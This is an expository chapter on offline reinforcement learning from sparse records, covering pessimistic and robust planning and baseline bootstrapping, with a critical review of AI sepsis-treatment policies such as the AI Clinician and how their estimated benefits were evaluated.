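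Suppose the owner of the worn machine is unsure only about the success rate of repairs, and 60 percent of the logged repairs worked. Repairing is worthwhile if the success rate is above 31.1 percent. With a 95 percent interval from Hoeffding's inequality, the lowest plausible rate exceeds this threshold only once there are 23 logged repairs. With fewer, the robust planner leaves the machine running and loses 1.59.

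Row-by-row sets can be far too cautious, partly because the worst model combines the worst allowed values from every row. Suppose a plan needs ten steps to succeed, each with an estimated success rate of 0.9 and a standard error of 0.05, and the set allows two standard errors in each row. The plan's estimated chance of success is 35 percent, but the worst model gives 0.8¹⁰, or 11 percent. If the estimates come from separate records, their errors are independent and partly cancel. Limiting the combined error to two standard errors gives a worst-case chance of about 25 percent.

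Large state spaces make the sets even wider. In the earlier example of a state-action pair that leads to 10,000 states with equal probability, 1,000 samples give an L1 error of about 1.81. A set that contains the true row must extend at least this far from the estimate, so the worst row in the set moves about 90 percent of the probability to the lowest-value state. If next-state values are spread evenly from 0 to 10, this lowers their average from about 5 to almost zero. A Hoeffding penalty applied directly to the average, at δ = 0.05, lowers it by only 0.43.

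Laroche and colleagues saw this caution in a five-by-five grid, where an agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching the opposite corner. Each move went in the chosen direction 75 percent of the time. The existing policy had a value of 0.4, and the optimal policy had a value of 0.6. Robust planning did worse than the plug-in policy. Its policies kept the agent in the middle of the grid, where the records were densest and the uncertainty smallest, instead of directing it to the goal.

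An uncertainty set can also represent possible changes in the environment after data collection, and more samples do not shrink such a set. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* studies this case for long-run average reward under generative sampling. After training, up to a share σ of the probability in each row may move elsewhere. The best worst-case average reward is at most σH₀ below the ordinary optimum, where the span H₀ measures how much the starting state matters. If σ = 0.0005 and H₀ = 100, the difference is at most 0.05. Ordinary plug-in planning is enough when the tolerated loss is well above this difference.

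For smaller tolerated losses, the required number of samples is SA/ε² times

min(H₀, H_σ) + σH_σ²,

where H_σ is the span of the robust problem. The paper proves matching upper and lower bounds, up to logarithms, and achieves the rate with plug-in methods. With both spans equal to 100, σ = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, the factor is 200. The best earlier guarantees had a factor of at least 10,000. The result assumes that every policy eventually settles into a single group of recurring states under every possible model, which excludes environments where the agent can get stuck in different places.

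### Keeping current practice where records are few

Laroche and colleagues propose baseline bootstrapping, which falls back on the existing policy where data are sparse. The analyst chooses a minimum count, and for every state-action pair observed fewer times than that, the new policy must take the action with the same probability as the existing policy. In each state, the planner assigns the remaining probability to the action with the highest value under the estimated model, among the actions that meet the minimum.

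Suppose doctors have treated 100 similar patients with three treatments, and the minimum count is 10.

| Treatment | Records | Observed survival | Current practice | Plug-in policy | Baseline bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 70% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 32 | 75% | 32% | 0% | 92% |
| C | 8 | 87.5% | 8% | 100% | 8% |

If the estimates for A and B are right, the new policy raises survival by 0.03. The unknown rate for C does not affect this gain because both policies give C to the same share of patients. The gain is still uncertain because the difference between A and B has a standard error of about 0.10, which a minimum count of 10 does not reduce.

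The paper proves that, with high probability, the new policy is better than the existing one or almost as good, but the error term in this guarantee is large. For the five-by-five grid with δ = 0.05, reducing the error term to 0.1 would require a minimum count of about 33 million. The evidence that minimum counts such as 10 and 20 are safe therefore comes from the experiments that used them.

In those tests, the researchers generated 100,000 data sets for each setting and measured the average result over all runs and over the worst 1 percent. On the grid, the plug-in policy did better than the existing policy on average, but it failed badly fairly often, even with large data sets, because some actions still had only one or two records. Baseline bootstrapping did at least as well as the existing policy even in the worst 1 percent of runs, except for slight losses when the minimum count was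 low and there was very little data.

One competing method subtracted a penalty from the rewards of rarely recorded actions, much as pessimistic value iteration does. It worked very well on average with a penalty coefficient of 0.003. At 0.002 or below, it behaved like the plug-in policy, and at 0.004 or above, it avoided the goal, like the robust planner. The researchers could find the right value because they knew the true environment. A hospital with only its records could not check its choice of coefficient this way.

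A variant of baseline bootstrapping lets the planner reduce the probability of a rarely recorded action but never increase it. If only two of the eight patients given treatment C had survived, the variant would stop using C, while the original method would keep giving it to 8 percent of patients. The variant has no safety guarantee, but it usually did better than the original method in tests. When the records come from the existing policy, common actions tend to be better than average, so dropping a rare action that looks bad is usually right. The variant's advantage disappeared when the records came from random actions. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) replaces the sharp cutoff with a limit on how far the policy may move from current practice, and the limit is tighter for more uncertain actions. It reports better average performance and better safety than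 the original method at a minimum count of 10.

All these versions require the analyst to know the existing policy. If it exists only as the habits of many doctors, the analyst has to estimate it from the same records.

### Planning over a shorter horizon

A planner can also reduce the effect of errors by using a smaller discount factor than the one in the true objective. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) shows that this can lower the policy loss even when computation is not a constraint. They argue that the resulting shorter horizon limits overfitting, the tendency to pick a policy that fits chance patterns in the data.

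When the rewards are known, the number of policies that could be optimal for some set of transition probabilities depends on the discount factor γ. At γ = 0 only immediate rewards matter, so there is one such policy if no rewards tie. The number never falls as γ rises, and for γ close to 1 it is usually at least A^(S−2), where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. With ten states and two actions, this lower bound is 256 of the 1,024 deterministic policies. A planner that can choose among more policies has more chances to find one that looks good only because of estimation error.

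The resulting bound on the policy loss has two parts. With n samples from each state-action pair and rewards between 0 and 1, it is

(γ_true − γ) / ((1−γ_true)(1−γ)) + 2/(1−γ)² · √( log(2SA·K/δ) / (2n) ),

where K is the number of policies that could be optimal at the planning discount factor γ. The first part is the loss from ignoring later rewards, and the second is the effect of estimation error. Lowering γ raises the first and reduces the second, so the best value can lie in between, and it rises as data accumulate.

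Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random MDPs with ten states, two actions and a true discount factor of 0.99, and estimated each one from 5 to 50 ten-step trajectories. The best discount factor for planning averaged between 0.4 and 0.65, an effective horizon of at most three steps, compared with 100 for the true discount factor. Every action in these MDPs leads to one of five randomly chosen states, so early mistakes probably have little lasting effect. Problems where actions have lasting consequences may need a much longer horizon.

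The bound is too loose for choosing γ. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 raises the first part of the bound to 90, out of a maximum of 100. Jiang and colleagues instead used cross-validation. They split the transitions into three parts, planned on two with each candidate γ, and evaluated the policy with the true discount factor in a model built from the third. The result was close to the best fixed choice at every sample size.

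*On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) connects the shorter horizon to robust planning. Planning with discount factor (1−x)γ gives the same policy as planning with γ against an adversary who, with probability x at each step, moves the process to a state of the adversary's choice. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 corresponds to planning for a jump to the worst state at about 9 percent of steps.

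Lowering the discount factor applies the same caution to every action, however many records the action has. In the single choice among 11 treatments, changing the discount factor has no effect, and the planner still picks the treatment with three survivors out of three. Consistent with this, Hu and colleagues conclude that a lower discount factor can be the only form of pessimism when the data set is large and has good coverage. When the data set is small or poor, they recommend adding it to another pessimistic method.

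A shorter horizon can also make a policy less safe. In the example of the plant that might break permanently, the risky action was best at γ = 0.99 and the safe action was best at γ = 0.9999. A planner that lowered the discount factor from 0.9999 to 0.99 to guard against estimation error would take the risk even if it knew the exact probability of a breakdown.

### Neural models without counts

When states are continuous, as in robotics, almost every recorded state is unique, so counting visits doesn't usefully measure uncertainty. Two methods from 2020, MOReL and MOPO, instead train several neural networks to predict the next state. MOReL treats a state-action pair as unknown if the networks' predictions differ by more than a threshold, and its model sends the agent from any unknown pair to a final state with a very low reward. MOPO subtracts a multiple of the networks' estimated uncertainty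 from the reward, so the penalty grows gradually as the agent moves away from the recorded data.

Both methods use the same reasoning as pessimistic value iteration, but its proof applies to them only if the penalty is at least as large as the actual error. Networks trained on the same records can make the same wrong prediction, and the penalty will then be small.

Laroche and colleagues adapted baseline bootstrapping to a neural network by replacing counts with a measure of how many recorded states are close to the current one. They tested it on a simulated helicopter with nine possible actions. Ordinary deep Q-learning, trained on the same fixed records, gave much worse policies than the existing one. With a minimum count of 8 or more, the bootstrapped version improved on the existing policy even when averaged over only the worst 10 percent of runs. They measured closeness by the ordinary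 distance between positions and velocities, which makes sense for a helicopter, but a suitable measure would be much harder to define for images or medical records.

In this early work, no method was best on every kind of data. Rashidinejad and colleagues report that methods that keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour tended to do better on records from near-experts, while methods that use a pessimistic model tended to do better on randomly collected data.

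### The dispute over pessimism

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, argue that the usual worst-case standard gives no reason to prefer pessimism. They study bandits in which every action has at least one record, and compare rules that pick the action with the highest

average recorded reward + α/√n(a).

A negative α gives a pessimistic rule, zero gives the plug-in policy, and a positive α gives an optimistic rule that favours uncertain actions. For any fixed set of counts with smallest count n_min, all of these rules have a worst-case loss of order 1/√n_min, up to logarithms, as long as α is not too far from zero. No other rule can improve on this worst-case loss by more than a logarithmic factor.

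Pessimism can do very badly when the well-recorded action is poor. Suppose the standard treatment saves only 10 percent of patients, one rare treatment saves everyone and the other nine save no one. With 1,000 records, the standard treatment has a lower bound of about 0.045. All three patients recorded as receiving the perfect treatment survived, but its lower bound is about zero. The pessimistic rule therefore keeps the standard treatment and loses 0.90 in survival probability, while the plug-in policy picks the perfect treatment.

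Xiao and colleagues also prove that no rule comes within a constant factor of the best possible loss on every bandit. With two actions, a rule biased towards one of them makes fewer mistakes when that action is better, and no single rule can match the correctly biased rule in both cases. But in this proof, an unbiased rule loses at most about 0.0000003 when there are 100 records of the less common action. The theorem therefore shows that this standard can't rank the rules, but not that choosing the wrong one would cause a large loss in these cases.

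The three rules need different data to do well.

| Rule | Condition for a small loss |
|---|---|
| Pessimistic | Some good action has many records |
| Optimistic | Every action worse than some good action has many records |
| Plug-in | Some good action has many records, and so does every worse action |

The condition for pessimism is usually the easiest to meet. Suppose 5 of 10 actions, chosen at random, have unlimited records and the others have one each. The pessimistic rule then has a smaller upper bound on its loss than the optimistic rule with probability at least 99.6 percent. This result compares bounds rather than actual losses. In simulations, however, the share of cases in which the pessimistic rule was the best of the three quickly approached 100 percent as the number of actions grew. With only two actions, the pessimistic and optimistic rules were each best half the time.

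Supporters of pessimism can reply that the worst case over all bandits includes those with hardly any records of the best action, where no method can do well. Pessimism has a clear advantage if the analysis covers only problems where the best action is well represented in the data. One such problem is the bandit from Rashidinejad and colleagues with 500 records and 125 million actions, where the plug-in policy loses 0.38. At δ = 0.05, the best action has a lower bound of about 0.64 and every action with a single record has a negative lower bound, so the pessimistic rule picks the best action.

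Xiao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different standard. They compare a rule's loss with the error in estimating the best action's value when that action is already known. The pessimistic rule's loss exceeds this error by at most a logarithmic factor, while the losses of the plug-in and optimistic rules can exceed it by any factor. The two papers therefore agree on the mathematics but differ on which problems a method should handle well. The answer depends on how the records were produced. Records from competent doctors probably include many uses of a good treatment, but a poor policy may have rarely taken the best action.

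Even with good coverage, pessimism is not always the best choice. If the best action makes up more than half of the records, an analyst who knows this can pick the most common action. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that the loss from doing so falls exponentially with the number of records. When the best action makes up two-thirds of 100 records, the expected loss is at most about 0.003. The pessimistic rule comes closer to picking the most common action as its penalty grows, but a penalty that large does badly when the best action makes up only a sixth of the records. No single penalty is optimal in both cases, and the analyst usually doesn't know which one applies. This conflict disappears when there is more than one state and a single decision in each, and the pessimistic rule is then close to optimal across the whole range of coverage.

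In experiments by Laroche and colleagues on random MDPs with 50 states and four actions, the best method also depended on the source of the records. When a nearly random policy had produced the records, the plug-in policy and the method with penalised rewards performed best, both on average and in the worst 1 percent of runs. Baseline bootstrapping was too cautious on small data sets. When the existing policy was already close to optimal, only baseline bootstrapping avoided large losses in the worst 1 percent of runs.

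## Treatment policies learned from hospital records

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Doctors raise a septic patient's blood pressure with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that constrict the blood vessels. Too much fluid can damage organs, and doctors disagree about how much to give and when to start vasopressors. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* explains that researchers often use sepsis as a benchmark because treatment is a sequence of decisions, the outcomes are serious, and large databases exist. It also names confounding as the main obstacle.

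The best-known system is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. It is a nearly textbook example of the plug-in approach, because it counts transitions between a finite number of states and then solves the resulting MDP.

### How the AI Clinician works

The records come from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care admissions to a Boston teaching hospital. The researchers used 17,083 admissions with sepsis. They took up to 72 hours of data around the onset of sepsis, divided each stay into four-hour steps, and described the patient at each step by 48 variables, such as blood pressure, laboratory results and age. They then built the MDP as follows:

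- **States.** A clustering algorithm sorted the patients' measurements into 750 groups of similar cases. Two further states represent death and survival.
- **Actions.** Fluids and vasopressors each have five dose levels, one for no treatment and four for the quartiles of the doses that doctors gave. Together they make 25 actions.
- **Rewards.** A patient who is alive after 90 days earns +100 at the end of the stay, and a patient who has died earns −100. The discount factor is 0.99.
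- **Transition probabilities.** These are the observed frequencies in a random 80 percent of the admissions.

To make the policy safer, the researchers allowed only actions that doctors took fairly often and excluded transitions seen fewer than five times. They solved the MDP by policy iteration, which alternates between computing a policy's value and improving the policy. They repeated the procedure 500 times with different clusterings and kept the policy whose estimated value had the highest lower confidence bound on the remaining 20 percent of the data.

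When tested on a second database of 79,073 admissions to other American hospitals, this policy had an estimated value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' decisions. It recommended less fluid than doctors gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30 percent of the time, while doctors gave them 17 percent of the time. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses happened to be close to the recommended ones.

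The estimated value of 84.5 amounts to a prediction that the policy would at least halve the number of deaths. Without discounting, a policy with mortality m has a value of 100·(1 − 2m), so 84.5 corresponds to a mortality of about 8 percent. The actual hospital mortality in the second database was 16.4 percent. Converting values to mortality this way overstates mortality, because discounting lowers the values (the doctors' 56.9 converts to 22 percent).

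### Ten records per state-action pair

With 750 states and 25 actions, the model has 18,750 state-action pairs. The training data contained 13,666 admissions. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues' 2019 reply to critics, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, gives an average stay of 14.42 steps. The data therefore held about 197,000 recorded decisions, or 10.5 per pair. Each pair has 752 possible next states, so the model has about 72 transition probabilities for every recorded decision.

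The distribution behind this average is very uneven. Drudi, Mollura and colleagues rebuilt the system from 20,496 admissions in the same database and found that doctors gave no vasopressor about 85 percent of the time (*A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care*, 2024). Applying that share to the original training data gives the following averages.

| Actions | Share of decisions | State-action pairs | Average records per pair |
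|---|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor (5 actions) | 85% | 3,750 | 45 |
| Some vasopressor (20 actions) | 15% | 15,000 | 2 |
| All 25 actions | 100% | 18,750 | 10.5 |

Even the average of two is misleading, since doctors give vasopressors mainly to patients in severe states. In mild states, many of these pairs must have no records. Yet the AI Clinician differs from current practice mainly in recommending vasopressors much more often, so its advice depends heavily on table entries with few records.

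The minimum of five removes the worst cases, such as a treatment given to a single patient who survived, but five records can still easily be unrepresentative by chance. In the earlier example of ten rare treatments with five records each, there was a 27 percent chance that at least one treatment would mislead the planner.

In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues argue that the system does not suggest actions that doctors almost never take. They report that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors took the recommended action more than 5 percent of the time. That threshold is low, because doctors choosing at random among the 25 actions would take each one 4 percent of the time. In the other 237 states, nearly a third, doctors took the recommended action in at most 5 percent of cases. The average state has about 263 records, so in a state of that size such a recommendation rests on 13 records or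 fewer.

### Checking the model against the records

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, objected that the original paper gave no evidence that the transition probabilities fitted the data. The reply reports a simulation of 2.5 million stays from the model under the doctors' policy, starting from randomly chosen states. The simulated mortality was 22.47 percent, compared with 22.5 percent in the data, and the average length of stay was almost exactly right.

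This is weaker evidence than it looks. The model is built from frequencies in stays under the doctors' policy, so it reproduces that policy's average result almost automatically. The simulation rarely visits state-action pairs that doctors rarely chose, so large errors there would barely change the average result. The AI policy visits different pairs, and the simulation does not test the model's accuracy on them.

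The recommendations also depend on how the states are defined. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), including three of the AI Clinician's creators, tested this in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. They used 19,275 patients from the same Boston database, with the same four-hour steps and 25 possible actions, and sorted the measurements into 100 clusters. When they reran the clustering algorithm from different random starting points, the new policies agreed with the first one on only about 26 percent of treatment choices. With 200 clusters, agreement with the first policy fell to 14 percent.

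Near-optimal policies can disagree in many states, so low agreement alone doesn't prove that the policies are bad. But a doctor who sees one recommended dose can't tell that a rerun on the same records would probably have produced a different one.

### What the value estimates measured

The figure of 84.5 comes from weighted importance sampling, a form of importance weighting that divides by the total weight. This reduces the variance but introduces some bias. The researchers assumed that the policy takes the recommended action 99 percent of the time and splits the other 1 percent evenly among the remaining 24 actions, because otherwise every patient whose doctor ever chose differently would have a weight of zero. Each agreement then multiplies a patient's weight by 0.99, and each disagreement multiplies it by 0.01/24. All else being equal, a patient whose doctor disagreed once has about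 1/2,400 the weight of one whose doctor never did. Every patient stays in the calculation, but most have almost no influence on the result.

Gottesman and colleagues learned a policy with 750 clusters and found that, on average, only 25 of 3,855 test patients had treatments that matched it throughout. These patients' stays averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients, because a shorter stay has fewer treatment decisions that could differ from the policy. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients.

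The alternative, computing the value in the estimated model, gave impossible results. The best conceivable value in that study, with no deaths and stays of normal length, was about 50. The model predicted about 70 for its own optimal policy, which would require no deaths and an average stay only about half as long. The optimizer's curse produces inflated forecasts like this.

The other evidence for the AI Clinician was that patients whose doses were close to the recommended ones had low mortality. A plot of mortality against the difference between the actual and recommended dose is U-shaped, with its lowest point near zero. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same plot for a policy that never treats anyone and for one that picks doses at random. Both plots were also U-shaped, and for vasopressors the three curves were indistinguishable. This happens because sicker patients receive larger doses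 and die more often, while most recommended doses are small on the scale of the plot. The difference therefore mostly reflects how much treatment a patient received, and so how ill the patient was.

In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues add the limitation that their own version of this plot averages the difference over a patient's stay. A patient who received a litre too much fluid and later a litre too little therefore counts as having followed the policy exactly.

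### When giving no treatment scores best

Jeter and colleagues pointed out that in the original paper, across the 500 models, a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors usually had a higher estimated value than the doctors' policy. This result was hard to believe, and they took it as a sign that something was wrong with the model or the evaluation.

The reply explains that the estimate for the zero-drug policy uses only patients who received neither drug, and these were the healthiest. It adds that the AI policy can't have benefited much from the same effect, because it recommends more vasopressors than doctors do and is very different from giving nothing. The explanation of the zero-drug score is convincing, and Gottesman and colleagues reached it independently when their own no-treatment policy scored highest. The defence of the AI policy's score is less convincing. Patients whose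 treatment matches a complicated policy throughout are also a selected group, as the short stays of the 25 matching patients show, and nobody knows how their risk compares with that of other patients.

Drudi and colleagues had the same problem on a larger scale. They repeated the clustering and planning 250 times for each of several policies and reported the best value among the 250 runs.

| Policy | Best estimated value | Best 95% lower bound |
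|---|---|---|
| Learned from six heart and breathing variables | 97.3 | 96.2 |
| Never treat | 92.9 | 91.3 |
| Learned from all 48 variables | 90.4 | 86.0 |
| Random doses | 82.6 | 82.6 |
| Doctors | 53.3 | 53.3 |

They concluded that the six variables are enough to build an effective system, but warned that these estimates don't guarantee an improvement over doctors. The other rows suggest that the estimates can't support either conclusion. By the paper's conversion, a value of 90 corresponds to 8.55 percent mortality, so withholding treatment from everyone would save more patients than the original AI Clinician's method.

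Picking the best of 250 runs explains much of this ranking. The estimates for the doctors' policy barely vary between runs, because every patient's treatment is relevant to it, so its best run is close to a typical one. The estimates for random doses vary widely, so the highest of 250 is very high. The lower confidence bounds don't prevent this, because they also come from a few patients. For nearly all the learned policies, the median of the 250 lower bounds was negative.

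Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) address the missing comparisons in a position paper, *Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Treatment Regimes Needs Critical Reexamination*. They ran more than 17,000 evaluations on sepsis records and found that the ranking of algorithms changed with the evaluation method and the definition of the MDP. In some settings a random policy scored higher than the learned ones. They recommend that every study include simple baselines, such as a model that imitates the doctors. Such baselines can reveal when an evaluation would give almost any policy a good score, though they can't establish that a learned policy is good.

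### Too little treatment for the sickest patients

Some of the learned policies were also medically implausible. Gottesman and colleagues observed that theirs tended to recommend minimal treatment for the most severely ill patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died anyway. The algorithm therefore rated actions that doctors had rarely or never tried as possibly better than treatments with known poor results. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) attributes to Jeter and colleagues the similar point that, for severely ill patients, common actions have consistently low estimated values, while rarer ones can have high but noisy values.

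Confounding can also lead a learned policy to recommend lighter treatment. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, found that their learned policies were biased against aggressive treatment because patients who received more of it were more likely to die. More records of severely ill patients who were treated lightly would make the estimates less noisy but would not remove the confounding.

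Jeter and colleagues rebuilt the system with one-hour steps, using 5,366 patients from the Boston database who had all received both fluids and vasopressors. In one patient, average blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum of 65 mmHg for much of a 15-hour period, during which the rebuilt system recommended no treatment. They attribute this to the reward, which depends only on survival and does not increase when blood pressure is restored.

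They also criticise the original four-hour steps. A patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover with a vasopressor within a single step. The record of that step may then show a normal blood pressure and a vasopressor, so the system could learn to give vasopressors to patients who don't need them.

Komorowski and colleagues reply that one trajectory from a different model, trained on a different and much sicker group of patients, shows nothing about the AI Clinician. The trajectory isn't evidence about the published policy, but it does show what the general method can produce. They defend their reward by pointing out that treatments that improve short-term measures such as blood pressure or urine output have sometimes worsened survival in trials. They accept that a four-hour time step is coarse and call it a compromise between the available data and the speed of the disease. They say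 the system is nowhere near ready for use on patients.

If the AI Clinician errs, it errs towards more vasopressor treatment, while other policies learned from the same database recommended too little treatment. An analyst therefore can't correct the problem by adjusting every recommendation in the same direction.

### Limiting the choice of treatments

Gottesman and colleagues advise researchers to consider only treatments with enough data and to look for policies close to what doctors already do. In their view, researchers can use records to learn which of the doctors' decisions worked best, but not to discover an excellent policy that nobody has tried. This approach gives up some possible improvement in exchange for a policy that researchers can evaluate from the records, much as baseline bootstrapping does.

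The simplest safeguard against sparse data is a minimum count, like the AI Clinician's. Another is to show the doctor several viable treatments, as the system by Liu, Greenstein and colleagues does. It estimates its confidence in each treatment and marks those that rarely occur in the training data, so the doctor can tell a recommendation based on six patients from one based on 600. Offering several treatments also makes a policy easier to evaluate, because more of the recorded patients received one of the suggested treatments.

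But giving the algorithm too few treatments to choose from can also cause errors. In one experiment, Gottesman and colleagues let the algorithm decide only when to put a patient on a breathing machine. It recommended this far more often than doctors did, because it had learned to recognise patients who needed more care and had no other way to provide it. The excess disappeared once the algorithm could also recommend fluids and vasopressors.

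A treatment that is common in the records isn't necessarily safe either. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, point out that the AI Clinician doesn't take into account the patient's earlier states, so it might recommend a sudden change in the vasopressor dose, contrary to usual practice. Both the old and the new dose can be common in the records even if doctors almost never switch directly from one to the other. They also note that the database doesn't include fluid that patients lose without anyone measuring it, so the system could recommend more fluid for a patient who is already visibly swollen with it.

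Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), a team that included three of the AI Clinician's creators, studied hazardous doses in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. They defined four hazards in sepsis treatment and checked how often the system's recommendations and the doctors' actual decisions involved each one. The AI Clinician made fewer hazardous choices than the doctors for three of the four hazards, and the difference for the fourth was not statistically significant. The team then added a penalty for hazardous choices to the reward and trained a new version, which was safer by this measure with no loss in estimated performance.

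This is useful evidence that the original policy was not full of obvious mistakes. But it covers only the hazards that the team thought of in advance, and the estimated performance comes from the same kind of retrospective evaluation as before. A penalty prevents a dangerous dose even where the records are sparse, because it comes from doctors' knowledge rather than from counts in the records.

### Medical dead ends

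Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) used the records to find treatments to avoid, rather than the best treatment. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, they define a dead end as a state from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows. A treatment can be harmful because it makes such a state more likely, even if the patient dies much later.

To find dead ends, they change the reward. Death gives −1, every other outcome gives 0, and there is no discounting. The optimal value of a state-action pair, Q_D(s,a), is then minus the lowest probability of death that any later sequence of treatments can achieve. In a dead end, it is −1 for every treatment. Their safety rule limits how often a policy may choose a treatment:

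π(a | s) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s,a).

If a treatment leads to a dead end with probability 0.3, the probability of death is at least 0.3, so Q_D is at most −0.3 and the rule allows the treatment at most 70 percent of the time. The rule forbids a treatment that always leads to a dead end. The method also trains a second network, with a reward of +1 for recovery, and uses it to confirm the first network's warnings. In records of septic patients, the researchers found apparent dead ends and found that doctors had sometimes given treatments that the method would have flagged.

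The approach needs less evidence than a search for the best policy, which must compare each treatment with all the alternatives. Ruling out a treatment requires evidence only about that treatment and what follows it. Even if most treatments in a state have too few records to rank, the records may still show that one treatment usually ends badly.

Sparse data can still hide a danger, because the calculation assumes the best possible treatment at every later step. For example, a nearly hopeless state might have ten rare treatments, each of which saves only 10 percent of patients and was given to three patients in the data. The chance that at least one of the 30 patients survived is 96 percent. If one did, a planner that uses the raw frequencies estimates the lowest achievable risk of death at 67 percent or less, when the true figure is 90 percent. Confounding causes the opposite error, because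 the method may attribute to a drug the deaths of patients who were already likely to die. Such false alarms are less harmful when the system only prompts a doctor to reconsider, but they could discourage doctors from using a treatment that the sickest patients need.

### Estimated and observed benefits

No patient in the sepsis studies above received treatment on the AI Clinician's advice. Its recommendations to neglect low blood pressure and to give the sickest patients minimal treatment were unsafe but were not carried out, and the number of lives saved is an estimate. Neither the critics nor the creators have shown that the system harmed or helped a patient. When the original paper appeared, Imperial College London's announcement, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, described plans to test the system in British hospitals and turn it into a commercial product.

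Liu, See and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, reviewed 21 studies from 2010 to 2019, 16 of them on drug doses, and concluded that the methods still needed validation in real clinical settings. One of the reviewed studies estimated that keeping blood sugar in the recommended range would lower the mortality of septic patients from 31 to 24.7 percent. This estimate came from simulating patients with transition frequencies from the study's own training data, so any errors in the model carried over into the estimate.

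Studies continue to report large estimated benefits. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Vital Signs in Patients With Traumatic Brain Injury*, trained a neural network on 2,198 patients and estimated that its policy would raise survival from 81.1 to 88.0 percent. Every two hours, the policy chooses among six ranges of blood pressure and six ranges of body temperature. It chose a blood pressure of 87.5 to 95 mmHg 498 percent more often than it occurred under the doctors, which works out at about 95 percent of all decisions. The study set out to find personalised treatment, but this policy gives nearly the same blood pressure target to everyone. More fundamentally, it treats blood pressure and temperature as choices, although they are measurements of the patient that a doctor can influence but not simply set. Patients with normal values may survive more often because they are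 less badly injured, in which case forcing the same values on other patients would not give the same result.

The strongest recent study from records addresses a much narrower question, which is when to add vasopressin, a second vasopressor, for patients with septic shock who are already receiving norepinephrine. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (JAMA, 2025), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues learned a rule from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals and tested it on three outside data sets with 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals. The rule would have started vasopressin in 87 percent of these patients, compared with the 31 percent whose doctors started it, and at lower doses of norepinephrine. After adjustment for recorded differences between patients, the odds of dying in hospital were 19 percent lower when treatment agreed with the rule (odds ratio 0.81, 95 percent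 confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). If mortality were 30 percent, that would reduce it to about 26 percent.

A single decision about when to start one drug needs far fewer state-action pairs than a grid of 25 doses, and agreement across many hospitals makes a chance result unlikely. The study still can't rule out unrecorded differences between patients whose treatment agreed with the rule and those whose treatment didn't. The rule would also give vasopressin to at least 56 percent of patients who didn't receive it, which is a large departure from practice. An earlier randomised trial gives some reason for caution. In *Vasopressin versus Norepinephrine Infusion in Patients with Septic Shock*, Russell and colleagues (2008) assigned 778 patients to one drug or the other and found no significant difference in 28-day mortality (35.4 percent with vasopressin and 39.3 percent with norepinephrine).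 That trial didn't test the learned timing rule, which would need its own randomised trial.

In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) built a model of patients from hospital records and used it to train a policy for insulin dosing. They compared the policy's recommendations with those of doctors, then used it to treat 16 hospital patients. Average daily blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L. There was no control group, and blood glucose often improves in hospital anyway, so the trial shows that the system can be used under supervision but not that it is better than a doctor.

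Insulin dosing is also an easier case than sepsis treatment. Insulin's effect appears within hours, staff can measure it with a drop of blood, and they can correct a slightly wrong dose at the next meal. In sepsis, the outcome that matters may be known only weeks later. *The Evidence Ladder* argues that a system should need more evidence the more immediate and irreversible its actions are. By that standard, a system that suggests hypotheses for researchers needs much less evidence than one that controls a drug pump.

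*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* describes most research on AI-guided fluid treatment for sepsis as retrospective and suited to generating hypotheses (SEP-1 is an American quality standard for sepsis care). The review considers AI appropriate for decision support at this stage, but not for unsupervised use.

### The doctor's role and the regulator's

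Most proposals leave the final decision to a doctor, who can reject a bad recommendation. How much this protects patients depends on how doctors respond to advice. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* tested this with the AI Clinician's suggestions. 86 intensive-care doctors prescribed fluid and vasopressor doses for cases drawn from a set of 24 patients. Seeing the AI's suggestion significantly changed what they prescribed. Adding a simple explanation did not increase its influence, and doctors who said they found the explanations useful were no more or less affected by them than other doctors. The doctors were not treating real patients, so the experiment did not measure harm, but it shows that an unsafe recommendation could affect treatment even when a doctor makes the final decision.

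Habli and colleagues describe a dilemma in which doctors gain little from the system if they work out their own answer before looking at its recommendation, but no longer provide an independent check if they accept the recommendation without doing so.

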